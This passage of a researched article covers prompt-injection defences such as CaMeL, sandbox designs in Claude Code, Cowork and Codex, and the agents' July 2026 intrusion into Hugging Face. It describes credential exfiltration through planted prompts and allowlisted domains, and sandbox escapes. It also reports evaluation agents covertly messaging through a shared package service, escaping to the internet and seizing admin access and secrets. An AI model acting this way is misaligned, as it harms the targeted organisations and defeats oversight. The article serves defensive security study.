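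David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection. OpenAI has admitted something similar, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, the standard term for a program that an attacker tricks into using permissions the attacker lacks. Engineers can fix ordinary confused deputies, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Designers should assume that whoever controls what the model reads can use any tool the model has. If that risk is unacceptable, a language model may not suit the job.

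He also repeats a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An assistant that reads email from strangers would then have only the tools we would let a stranger use. The rule is sound, but if we applied it strictly to a coding agent, the agent could no longer edit the user's program after reading a stranger's documentation.

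### Training and filters

Some defences aim to make the model less likely to follow instructions in outside text. Developers train models to give the system prompt and the user priority over anything a tool returns. They can also mark outside text as data, repeat the user's request after it, or have a second model find and remove any instructions in it. These methods work only some of the time. Willison argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

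Filters also tend to do better against fixed attacks than against attackers who adapt. Ma and colleagues tried ten defences on five models, first against a fixed set of attacks and then against an attacker that revised its attempts after seeing which ones worked. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak OpenAI model, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of the revised ones. Agents also completed a quarter to a half fewer harmless tasks when PIGuard or one other filter was in use, because the filters removed material the agents needed.

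Attacks succeeded most often when the user's request was vague. With no defence, the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user had left the choice of action to the content, as with a to-do list. For the two more precise kinds of request, the rates were 63.9% and 43.3%. Filters help least with vague requests, since a malicious item on a to-do list can look like any other item. Against PIGuard, the revised attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time with vague requests and 17.3% when the user had specified everything.

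### What the success rates measure

Frontier models resist prompt injection much better. Anthropic reports that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt, they succeeded around 5 to 6% of the time.

Much of this difference is arithmetic, because the second figure is the chance that at least one attempt in a hundred works. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, that would be

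1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or 9.5%. Because the 0.1% is a rounded figure, the answer could be anywhere from about 5 to 14%. The measured rate is at the low end of this range, even though the attackers could learn from their failures. A likely reason is that attempts aren't independent, since some situations are easy to exploit and others hold up however often someone tries. The earlier Claude Opus 4.5 shows this more clearly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives its rates as 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for a hundred, whereas independent attempts would have given 99%.

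*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They broke every model, including one that Meta had trained specifically to resist injected instructions. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in line with attempts throughout, with no sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to find. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also concealed it, so a user who read only that answer would not have noticed. The organisers gave participants more information than real attackers usually have, and they treat the results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

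The rate also depends heavily on who is attacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports results from a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 fixed attacks. Against Fable 5.1, 0.1% of single attempts succeeded, as did 1.0% of attackers with 15 attempts. The rate after 15 attempts was 9.2% for the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most. But Gray Swan also tested Fable 5.1 on coding tasks with an automated attacker that it had trained on the same scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets. This attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and broke 31 of the 40 scenarios within 200 tries each. With Anthropic's additional detectors on, it still succeeded in 2.05% of attempts and broke 18 scenarios.

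With the detectors on, attacks succeeded against the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 in only 5 of the 40 scenarios, so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to fool. Older results can also understate a model's vulnerability to new attacks. The Decoder had reported a 2.0% attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts. In the September system card, which covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, the rate was 4.8%.

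TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate in OpenAI's tests was about 0.05% for direct attacks, which came through the chat, and 3.77% for indirect attacks, which were in content that an agent processed. The indirect rate matters more for an assistant that reads other people's email.

If an attack succeeds 0.1% of the time, an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand people's assistants can expect about one success without retrying. An attacker targeting a particular company needs to try repeatedly, and each failure gives the company a chance to notice. That attacker also usually can't rehearse against the exact system, whereas Gray Swan's attackers could.

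### CaMeL on a harmless request

The other kind of defence limits what can happen if a model obeys the wrong text. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, does this by dividing an agent's work between two models and a piece of ordinary software.

Willison explains it with a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads the notes also decides what to do next, so anyone who can edit the notes can influence that decision. CaMeL gives the request to a model called the planner, which never sees the notes. The planner writes out the whole job in advance as a short program in a restricted version of Python, roughly like this:

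```
notes = find_latest_notes()
title = ask_reader("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which contains no AI, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the notes and stores them where the planner can't access them. For the next two lines, it passes the notes to a second model, the reader, which has no tools and can only answer the question in the form the plan requires, such as a valid email address. If the notes contain an injection, it may well change the reader's answer, but the reader can't send or delete anything, and the remaining steps of the plan stay the same.

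The reader might still return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison proposed a similar pair of models in 2023 and acknowledges that his design had this flaw. CaMeL handles it by labeling each value with its source and who may read it. Anything derived from that value inherits the labels. Because the address came from the notes, the interpreter treats it as no more trustworthy than the notes.

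Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might always allow the assistant to fetch notes, but allow it to send email only to addresses the user trusts. If the reader returns Bob's usual address, the email goes out. If it returns an unfamiliar one, the assistant asks the user first. The policy can also check whether Bob may read the document, so that an attacker can't have the payroll sent to Bob by changing the title in the notes. But if Bob may read both documents, the attacker could still cause him to get the wrong one.

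CaMeL provides much of what a parameterised query does, because the planner sets the structure of the task before any outside text arrives. The policy check is the kind of monitor that Schneider studied.

### Fewer attacks and fewer completed tasks

The usual benchmark, AgentDojo, has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 goals for attackers, in settings such as banking and office work. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested. CaMeL labels values by where they came from, so rewording an injection doesn't help an attacker much. However, it also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models.

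*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents built from five models, using an adapted version of AgentDojo. One of the researchers had also worked on CaMeL. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it. The benefit varied a lot between models. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though stronger attacks might have worked. The experiments used no policies, so the improvement came entirely from separating the planner from the data.

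On another benchmark made up of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the reduction was 13.4 points. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks on the original AgentDojo, though this figure is second-hand.

Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the planner having to commit to a plan before it sees any data. If the notes say that a colleague has the latest version of Bob's document, an ordinary agent can message the colleague, but the plan above has no line for that. In other cases, an agent that had no data for the requested dates returned data for nearby ones, and the plan continued regardless. Stronger models write plans that allow for more possibilities, so these failures may continue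 to become less common. But even a very good planner has to guess what steps a to-do list requires if it isn't allowed to read the list.

Some related designs reduce performance less. In tests by Ma and colleagues, performance fell by at most 7 points with either Progent, which restricts an agent to the tools that seem necessary for the user's request, or ROPE, which allows sensitive details such as a payee only if they trace back to the user. No more than 11% of attacks got past either one, even when requests were vague. Several of the same researchers designed ROPE, so independent tests would be useful.

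CaMeL also takes longer, because it calls two models. Tallam and Miller estimate that going through ten emails could take more than ten seconds at GPT-4's speed. However, the reader's job is easy enough for a small model, and Willison points out that such a model could run on the user's own computer. The company that provides the planner would then never see the notes.

### What CaMeL leaves open

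CaMeL treats the user's prompt as trusted. If an employee pastes in a prompt that an attacker prepared, the planner will plan the attacker's task, and only the policies can stop it. Tallam and Miller add that CaMeL doesn't inspect what the assistant finally tells the user, so a sentence planted in a document can appear in a summary and mislead the reader.

Information can also leak without any forbidden action. If a plan fetches a harmless web page once for each name on a private list, the page's owner can learn the length of the list by counting visits. An error that occurs only when a secret has a certain value reveals one bit, much like Lampson's open file. Untrusted data can also determine which of the planner's alternatives the interpreter follows. Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference would forbid this if the choice changed anything an outsider could see. Peters-Gill and colleagues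 acknowledge that the interpreter fails to track some of these dependencies and may wrongly label a value as trusted.

Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says depending on users for this makes him nervous. If the policies are too strict, the assistant keeps asking for approval until people say yes without reading the requests.

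The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and a coordinator assigned them work. A user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which trusted the request because the coordinator was, in effect, its user. An instruction planted in the database therefore reached the messaging agent's planner, and the applicants' details also went to an outside address.

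They proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any such team with access to untrusted data can be given a request that lets the data change what an agent does. Anthropic has warned of a similar problem, in which an agent trusts another agent's report more than the web page behind it because the report came from "us". As a remedy, Peters-Gill and colleagues propose a parameterised query for agents. The coordinator sends a fixed instruction and puts anything that came from a tool in a separate set of values, which the receiving planner can't read. No attack in their tests succeeded against this version, but it scored another 3.2 points lower on average on the maintenance benchmark.

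CaMeL is one of six designs in "Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections", a 2025 paper that Willison has also reviewed. The paper calls it unlikely that general-purpose agents can give reliable safety guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences rely on current language models. It describes agents with narrower jobs as more promising.

A coding agent is a hard case because one of its tools runs programs. CaMeL's interpreter treats running a program as a single step, even though the program may open hundreds of files and connections, so a sandbox and egress controls have to restrict those. Tallam and Miller point out that a sandbox that permits email can't distinguish a recipient chosen by the user from one chosen by an injection. CaMeL's labels make this distinction possible by recording where the address came from.

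## Three sandbox designs in Anthropic's products

Few companies explain in detail how their sandboxes work. Willison (2026) often complains about this because it is hard to know how far to trust an undocumented sandbox, but he praised the account that Anthropic published in May 2026. It covers three products: the chatbot at claude.ai, the coding agent Claude Code, and Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work. Anthropic is describing its own products, but a good part of the account is about what went wrong.

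Anthropic divides the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do, and its sandboxes limit the damage. Better training has reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as people give agents more access. The company says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

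### A temporary container on a server

When a claude.ai user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for a chart, Claude can write a program and run it in a container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files last only for that session, and no code runs on the user's computer.

On Linux, operators build a container from several features of the kernel. Namespaces give a group of processes its own version of resources that programs normally share, such as the file system, the list of running processes or the network connections. The charting program might therefore have access to the spreadsheet and a copy of Python, but not to any other customer's files. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time the processes can use.

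The usual filter for system calls on Linux is seccomp. A process gives the kernel a short set of rules, and the kernel checks every later system call against them before acting on it. The rules can allow a call, make it fail or end the program, and neither the process nor any program it starts can remove them. The filter receives only the number that identifies the call and the call's numeric arguments. When a program opens a file by name, the argument is the address in memory where the name is stored, and the filter can't read the name itself. It can therefore block all opening of files, but the namespaces have to control which particular files a program can open.

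Permitted system calls would otherwise reach the host's kernel, so claude.ai uses gVisor, the imitation kernel, to handle them. For anything gVisor can't do alone, such as getting data from the disk, it makes its own request to the real kernel, and a strict seccomp filter limits which requests it can make. With gVisor, programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and a few programs don't work because the imitation is incomplete.

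The container has no access to the user's computer, so it cannot reach passwords stored there. A setting controls the container's network access, which is off by default for Enterprise customers, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*.

Hostile code that took over the whole container would have only one session's files, and gVisor and the isolated servers would still surround it. If those barriers failed too, the threat would mainly be to Anthropic and its other customers, so the company mostly did conventional security work to prepare, such as configuring networks and the logins between its own services. This design is the least useful of the three, because Claude can't work on the user's own files or keep a workspace between sessions.

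### Approval fatigue

Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running most commands or using the network. Developers can usually judge such requests because they know what the commands do. But users approved about 93% of the prompts. Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, and this approval fatigue appeared within weeks.

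If nearly all the requests were harmless, a careful user would also have approved nearly all of them, so the 93% figure doesn't by itself prove carelessness. A better measure would be the share of harmful requests that users approved, which Anthropic does not report. In Anthropic's data, experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. That may be a sensible way to supervise, but the user has to notice when the agent goes off course, which gets harder as commands grow more complicated or several agents work at once.

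Anthropic's remedy was a sandbox in which Claude can run commands without asking. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, this reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. People can give each remaining prompt more thought, although the figure doesn't measure security.

Claude Code can also let a classifier approve actions in place of the user. The classifier blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it misses about one in six overeager actions. Anthropic describes it as a layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

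### The sandbox on the developer's machine

On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox uses bubblewrap, a small program that starts a command in its own namespaces. On a Mac it uses Seatbelt, Apple's built-in system for restricting programs. Either way, the computer's ordinary kernel enforces the restrictions, which also apply to any program that the command starts. The sandbox adds little delay because it doesn't have to boot a second operating system.

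*Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent uses bubblewrap to make the entire file system read-only and then make the project's folders writable again. Claude Code's defaults have a similar effect. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands can write only inside the current folder, but they can read the whole computer except for certain denied folders. This broad read access is convenient because a program under repair may need libraries from all over the machine. However, commands in the sandbox may also be able to read login details in ordinary files unless someone has excluded them.

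A sandboxed command has no network connection of its own, only a local link to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for it. The proxy checks each requested domain against an allowlist and asks the user about any new one. The limits on files and on the network depend on each other. If hostile code could use the network freely, it could send out the developer's login details, and if it could change any file, it could alter the system to get network access.

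The proxy checks only the domain name. It doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't inspect what the code is sending, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to disguise where a connection goes. A customer can install a different proxy that decrypts and inspects everything. That proxy can apply much finer rules, but every document and password that leaves the sandbox passes through it in readable form, so it needs at least as much protection as the sandbox.

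The sandbox also covers only part of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that the sandbox confines shell commands, while Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. Connectors, which link the agent to other services, and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, may run on the host without a sandbox. A command that fails in the sandbox can run again outside it if the user approves. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and continues without it. Administrators can change both behaviors. For unattended work, Anthropic tells users to put all of Claude Code inside a boundary, such as a container.

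Code that took full control of a sandboxed command could ruin the project and read much of the data on the computer, but the proxy would still limit where it could send data. If the code took over the kernel, none of these restrictions would hold, because the kernel enforces them.

### A virtual machine for office workers

Most people who use Claude Cowork aren't programmers, and Anthropic thought it unreasonable to ask them to judge whether a shell command is safe. It wanted a boundary that was always on and didn't depend on their approval, so the first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer, using Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor.

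Code in the virtual machine makes its system calls to the virtual machine's own Linux kernel, behind an additional filter. Cowork makes a folder chosen by the user available inside the virtual machine as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. A folder can contain links to files elsewhere, so the software has to check where a link leads before allowing access. The user's login details stay in the host's password store. The virtual machine gets a token valid for one session and filters its own network traffic.

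In this version, no program outside the virtual machine could grant an exception. Claude Code does have such a program, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a tired user could get it to run something outside the sandbox. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's controlling program to the host and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. It judged that this had little effect on security, since the virtual machine still confined the code. Claude's file tools now depended on permission checks in the desktop application.

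Anthropic listed six main isolation mechanisms for the virtual machine. Two were outside the machine's kernel, so they would still work if an attacker took full control inside the machine. The other four relied on that kernel. Anthropic wrote that the only parts of the host visible from inside the machine were the chosen folder and Claude's own settings folder.

Two months later, researchers at the company Accomplish AI showed that this was wrong in an important case. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that code with full control of the virtual machine could read and write files across the user's Mac, including login details. The researchers estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed. Anthropic closed their report as "informative" without fixing the problem directly, but the next version of Cowork ran in the cloud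 by default.

A cloud session is closer to the claude.ai design. It runs in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and all its traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox that the code can't reconfigure or bypass. The sandbox holds only tokens that expire within hours, and the credentials for connectors never enter it. To get a file from the user's computer, the agent has to go through the desktop application, which serves only files from folders the user has connected. Anthropic points out that these files are processed on its servers instead of staying on the device, so the user's computer is safer but the company handles more of the user's data. The local version remains for existing installations. Anthropic's *Security and data handling* adds that chats and Cowork sessions in Claude for Government always run their code in the local virtual machine.

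### How OpenAI's Codex compares

On a developer's machine, Codex uses much the same parts as Claude Code: Seatbelt on a Mac, and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a default in which commands can write only to the workspace and have no network access. That is slightly stricter than Claude Code, which lets the user approve one domain at a time. But turning the network on gives Codex unrestricted access unless the user also enables a proxy with an allowlist, which is off by default. Vaughan explains that when the proxy is in use, a seccomp filter blocks the calls a program would use to open its own connections. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that, for its own work, the company allows Codex to reach expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, instead of simply turning the network on.

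The cloud version of Codex downloads packages in a setup phase, which has network access and any passwords it needs. Codex then removes the passwords and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts work. An agent repairing our crashing program would have the package but no connection through which to leak anything. If it found halfway through that it needed another package, it couldn't download it unless someone had enabled internet access in advance.

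OpenAI's Codex can also send approval requests to a reviewing agent instead of the user. The agent reviews only actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox. If the review fails or times out, the action does not go ahead.

Hardly any evidence shows which of these designs is stronger. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. Contestants at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking competition, demonstrated flaws in the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that needed the tools' unsafe modes, so an attacker could exploit these flaws while the victim used the tool normally.

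### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code to Anthropic. In three of them, code ran before the user had consented to anything.

A developer might download a stranger's project to review a proposed change. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before working in it, but it used to read the project's settings first. Those settings can define a hook, which is a command that runs automatically, so the stranger's command could run before the question appeared. Rashidi checked two such flaws in the US government's vulnerability database. Before the user had confirmed anything, one allowed a project's code to run and the other could leak data, including the keys to the user's Anthropic account. Anthropic has patched both.

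The fix was to wait to load a project's settings until the user has accepted the folder. A stronger sandbox for shell commands would not have helped, because hooks run outside it. The mistake was treating a settings file as data when part of it was a program. Anthropic now advises developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on their disk.

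Relying on the user's consent also has limits. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, a researcher sent an Anthropic employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup tasks, the prompt asked Claude to send the employee's cloud login details to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 trials. Because the instruction came from the user, Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound network traffic would stop such an attack. When staff posted the prompt in the company's chat system to discuss it, someone pointed out that some internal agents read those messages. Staff then added a distinctive marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

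### What an allowlist entry permits

An allowlist would normally stop that theft because it would not include the attacker's address. In Cowork's case, an outside researcher found a way to get data out through an address on the allowlist.

Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on the list. The researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the list.

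This case led Anthropic to treat each entry as permission to use every function at the address, with any account the agent has a key for. The agent in our repair job needs the registry to download packages, but a registry may also accept uploads from anyone with an account. Anthropic similarly warns that allowing the whole domain of GitHub, where many developers keep their code, can open a path for data to leave. Lampson's customer had the same problem with the bill, which served a legitimate purpose but could also carry data out.

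To permit downloads but not uploads, the proxy has to inspect the requests. Anthropic added a proxy that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's servers and passes only requests with the token issued to that session, so an attacker's key no longer works. This proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from those of any other customer. Presumably an attacker who controlled the whole virtual machine could interfere with it. The cloud version of Claude Code puts a comparable check outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, the GitHub proxy there checks, for example, that the agent is sending code only to the permitted branch of the project, and then adds the real login token, which the agent never holds.

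Each of these proxies handles one service, so a company whose agents use fifty services would need fifty sets of rules and have to revise them whenever a service added a function. A list of allowed addresses is much easier to maintain, and it is still better than listing what to forbid. Rashidi cites a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public projects, in which between 69% and 98.6% of the lists could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass.

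### Established parts and custom parts

Anthropic wrote in May that the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp had all been dependable, while the allowlist proxy it had built itself had failed. It concluded that developers should be wary of custom components, because attackers have tested the established ones for far longer than any company can test its own.

This is good advice, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Established parts do fixed, well-understood jobs, such as separating two kernels. Custom parts usually handle whatever is new about the product, and nobody sold a tested proxy that could determine which Anthropic account a request should use. Cowork's failure in July doesn't fit the pattern either. It depended partly on a flaw in the Linux kernel, which is very established software, and partly on how Anthropic had set up file sharing with the host.

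akingscote (2026), in *Sandboxing and AI*, a security engineer's long survey of the available products, recommends nearly the opposite for some purposes. An off-the-shelf sandbox may be enough for a coding agent on a developer's machine, but for cyber evaluations the survey advises operators to build their own system for maximum control. The disagreement is partly about words, since that system would consist of established parts such as gVisor, nested inside one another and monitored throughout. The operator would still have to write the rules that connect them, and most of the failures Anthropic reported were in work of that kind.

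### Isolation that shut out the monitoring

Many companies install software on employees' computers to detect suspicious programs. When Anthropic offered Cowork to such companies, their security teams asked why this software couldn't see inside Cowork's virtual machine. The barrier that isolated Claude's code from the host also blocked the host's security software from monitoring that code, so the virtual machine appeared as a single opaque process.

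Anthropic lets administrators export logs of what Cowork did, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, an earlier Anthropic help page, stated that Cowork activity didn't appear in audit logs or in the company's interface for compliance checks. The compliance interface now includes that activity. The customer's own monitoring software still can't inspect the virtual machine, and it can monitor even less of a cloud session, which doesn't run on the customer's computer.

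The allowlist failure is also hard to detect from a log, because if an injection causes Claude to upload files to a permitted address, the upload appears as a successful authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, although this adds delay and misses some attacks.

### Files that trusted programs use later

A sandbox confines a process but not the files that process leaves behind. When a program outside the sandbox opens one of those files, the program acts with its own permissions, which may be the developer's.

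In July 2026 the security company Pillar Security published examples of sandbox escapes from four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that in almost every case the agent could get around the sandbox without breaking it, by writing something that a trusted program outside would later run, load, scan or treat as safe. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that three vendors had issued patches, while Google had downgraded the two findings about its tools. Many of these cases are closer to an open path than to the escapes described in both titles, because the designers had deliberately shared the project folder with the host and assumed that its contents would stay inert.

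A project folder contains many files that other software acts on. An editor may read one to decide which version of Python to start, and a version-control program, which records changes to the code, may run commands listed in another whenever the developer saves a change. The sandbox can treat these files as text because the agent only writes text to them. Like pickle files, they act as programs only when other software opens them.

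Anthropic warns that if a sandboxed session can write to Claude Code's configuration files, it can leave behind hooks or permissions that take effect outside the sandbox the next time the user starts the program. Anthropic's tool for sandboxing all of Claude Code blocks writes to the best-known of these files. On Linux, this protection doesn't reliably cover projects that the agent creates during the session, so Anthropic tells users to review those afterwards. Codex similarly keeps its own settings and the version-control records read-only, even in a folder where the agent can change everything else.

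These lists protect only the files that the designers thought of, and a newly installed editor extension can act on a previously harmless file in a way that makes it dangerous. A more general defence would be to mark every file the agent writes and have other programs refuse to act on marked files, much as Microsoft blocks macros in documents from the internet. CaMeL marks values inside an agent in a similar way. But ordinary development tools don't check for such marks, and copying a file or adding it to a shared project could remove them. The developer could also open the agent's work only inside another sandbox, but this postpones the problem until the repaired program has to run with real data and a real network connection.

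## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

A trusted program outside the sandbox is a bigger risk when many sandboxes share it. In OpenAI's research environment, one such program supplied software packages to agents in separate containers. The agents used it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. In July 2026, they broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

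Most of the public evidence comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a separate assessment the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They conducted it for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, and OpenAI gave them access to its records.

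### Separate containers and one package service

OpenAI's environment gave each model run its own container, with tools such as a command line and Python. Other controls set the container's network access, which varied with the task. Some containers were supposed to have no internet access, while others could read web pages through a central cache or install packages.

The containers got packages from an internal copy of Artifactory, a commercial product that downloads packages from public registries and stores them for reuse. They were not supposed to contact the registries directly. This arrangement made installation more reliable and reduced direct contact with outside systems.

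OpenAI also meant most agents to work alone, except in tasks where it gave them a tool for collaborating. But the agents sent their requests to the same package service, and many used the same login.

Lampson's transitivity rule would have required OpenAI either to confine the service as tightly as the agents or to trust it completely. The service had to download packages from the internet, so OpenAI couldn't confine it that tightly. OpenAI relied on it to pass on only packages, but it had several unknown flaws.

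The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to obtain a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability.

### How the service carried messages and traffic

At first the agents could communicate without exploiting a flaw, because they shared a login that let them store files on the service and read each other's files. This was a storage channel in Lampson's sense.

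In early July OpenAI withdrew the shared login from new jobs. Agents soon found another place on the service where they could leave short notes with only the access they needed to install packages. Wijk and colleagues say that, as they understand it, the product isn't explicitly designed to stop its users from communicating. The agents sent longer files in hundreds or thousands of pieces. Between July 8 and July 13 they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

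The agents escaped to the internet through the package service, which had internet access and previously unknown flaws that let them send their own requests through it. OpenAI blocked some of the vulnerable functions in early July, but the agents found others. In at least one case, on July 9, the ordinary network controls stopped an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its container and was trying to connect to the internet. That agent got out through the package service instead.

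The message board made every flaw more useful. Suppose that 1,200 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If they can't communicate, we would expect about one of them to get out. If they share what they find, there is a chance of

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

that at least one agent finds the way out and all the others can learn it. Isolating agents from each other is therefore part of isolating them from the internet.

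### Warnings in May and June

On May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on the internet, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to get the documents through the package service, but the attempt left a file there. On May 12, another agent needed a missing file of protein data and wrote a note asking any other agent to "upload if found!" The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own.

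By May 26, agents had internet access through the package service, partly thanks to information from the message board. The same day, other agents used the web cache to reach Hugging Face and created a repository there with login details that strangers had accidentally made public. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July intrusion, which came more than six weeks later.

Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board, as well as some forbidden internet access, but this did not lead to a wider response. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. The responders traced it to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the service both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff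 still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents kept going for another week, until their traffic made the service unavailable late on July 4. On July 5, investigators found that someone had taken administrator control of the service, and they shut it down. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the message board, and reported a flaw to the vendor. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents reached a public website again just after midnight UTC on July 8.

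According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, but the June 27 responders had already identified it. The company repaired a server when it had enough information to also ask why its agents were working together to escape their sandboxes, and it should have done so.

These missed warnings were themselves a containment failure. Any sandbox may have an unknown flaw, so its operators need alarms and someone who will stop a run when an alarm goes off. The alarm of June 27 and the investigation that followed both worked, but the decision to let the run continue gave the agents more time, which no improvement to the sandbox could have undone.

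### The intrusion and its discovery

On July 10, an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login details in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. From July 11 to 13, agents used these logins and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to gain much more access. Some of the datasets they uploaded made Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets or run commands, so here too a data file could act as a program.

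The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of servers managed together). Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agents also used accounts on four other services.

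Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI got in touch on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's own research systems. On July 19 they gained administrator control of a cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Agents running a different model regained control of the package service using material that earlier agents had left in its storage. Deleting each container after its task did not make the agents memoryless in Lampson's sense, because the shared service kept what they had stored there.

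An alert on July 19 finally led OpenAI to stop the evaluation. The next day its investigators found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and on July 21 the company announced that its models had carried out the attack. It reported no effect on customer data or its products.

That first announcement, by OpenAI (2026), described the test environment as "highly isolated" and did not mention the events of May and June. It also called one of the two models involved "pre-release". A week later, OpenAI said this model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, though customers use it with more safeguards.

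### The 198 unsolved tasks

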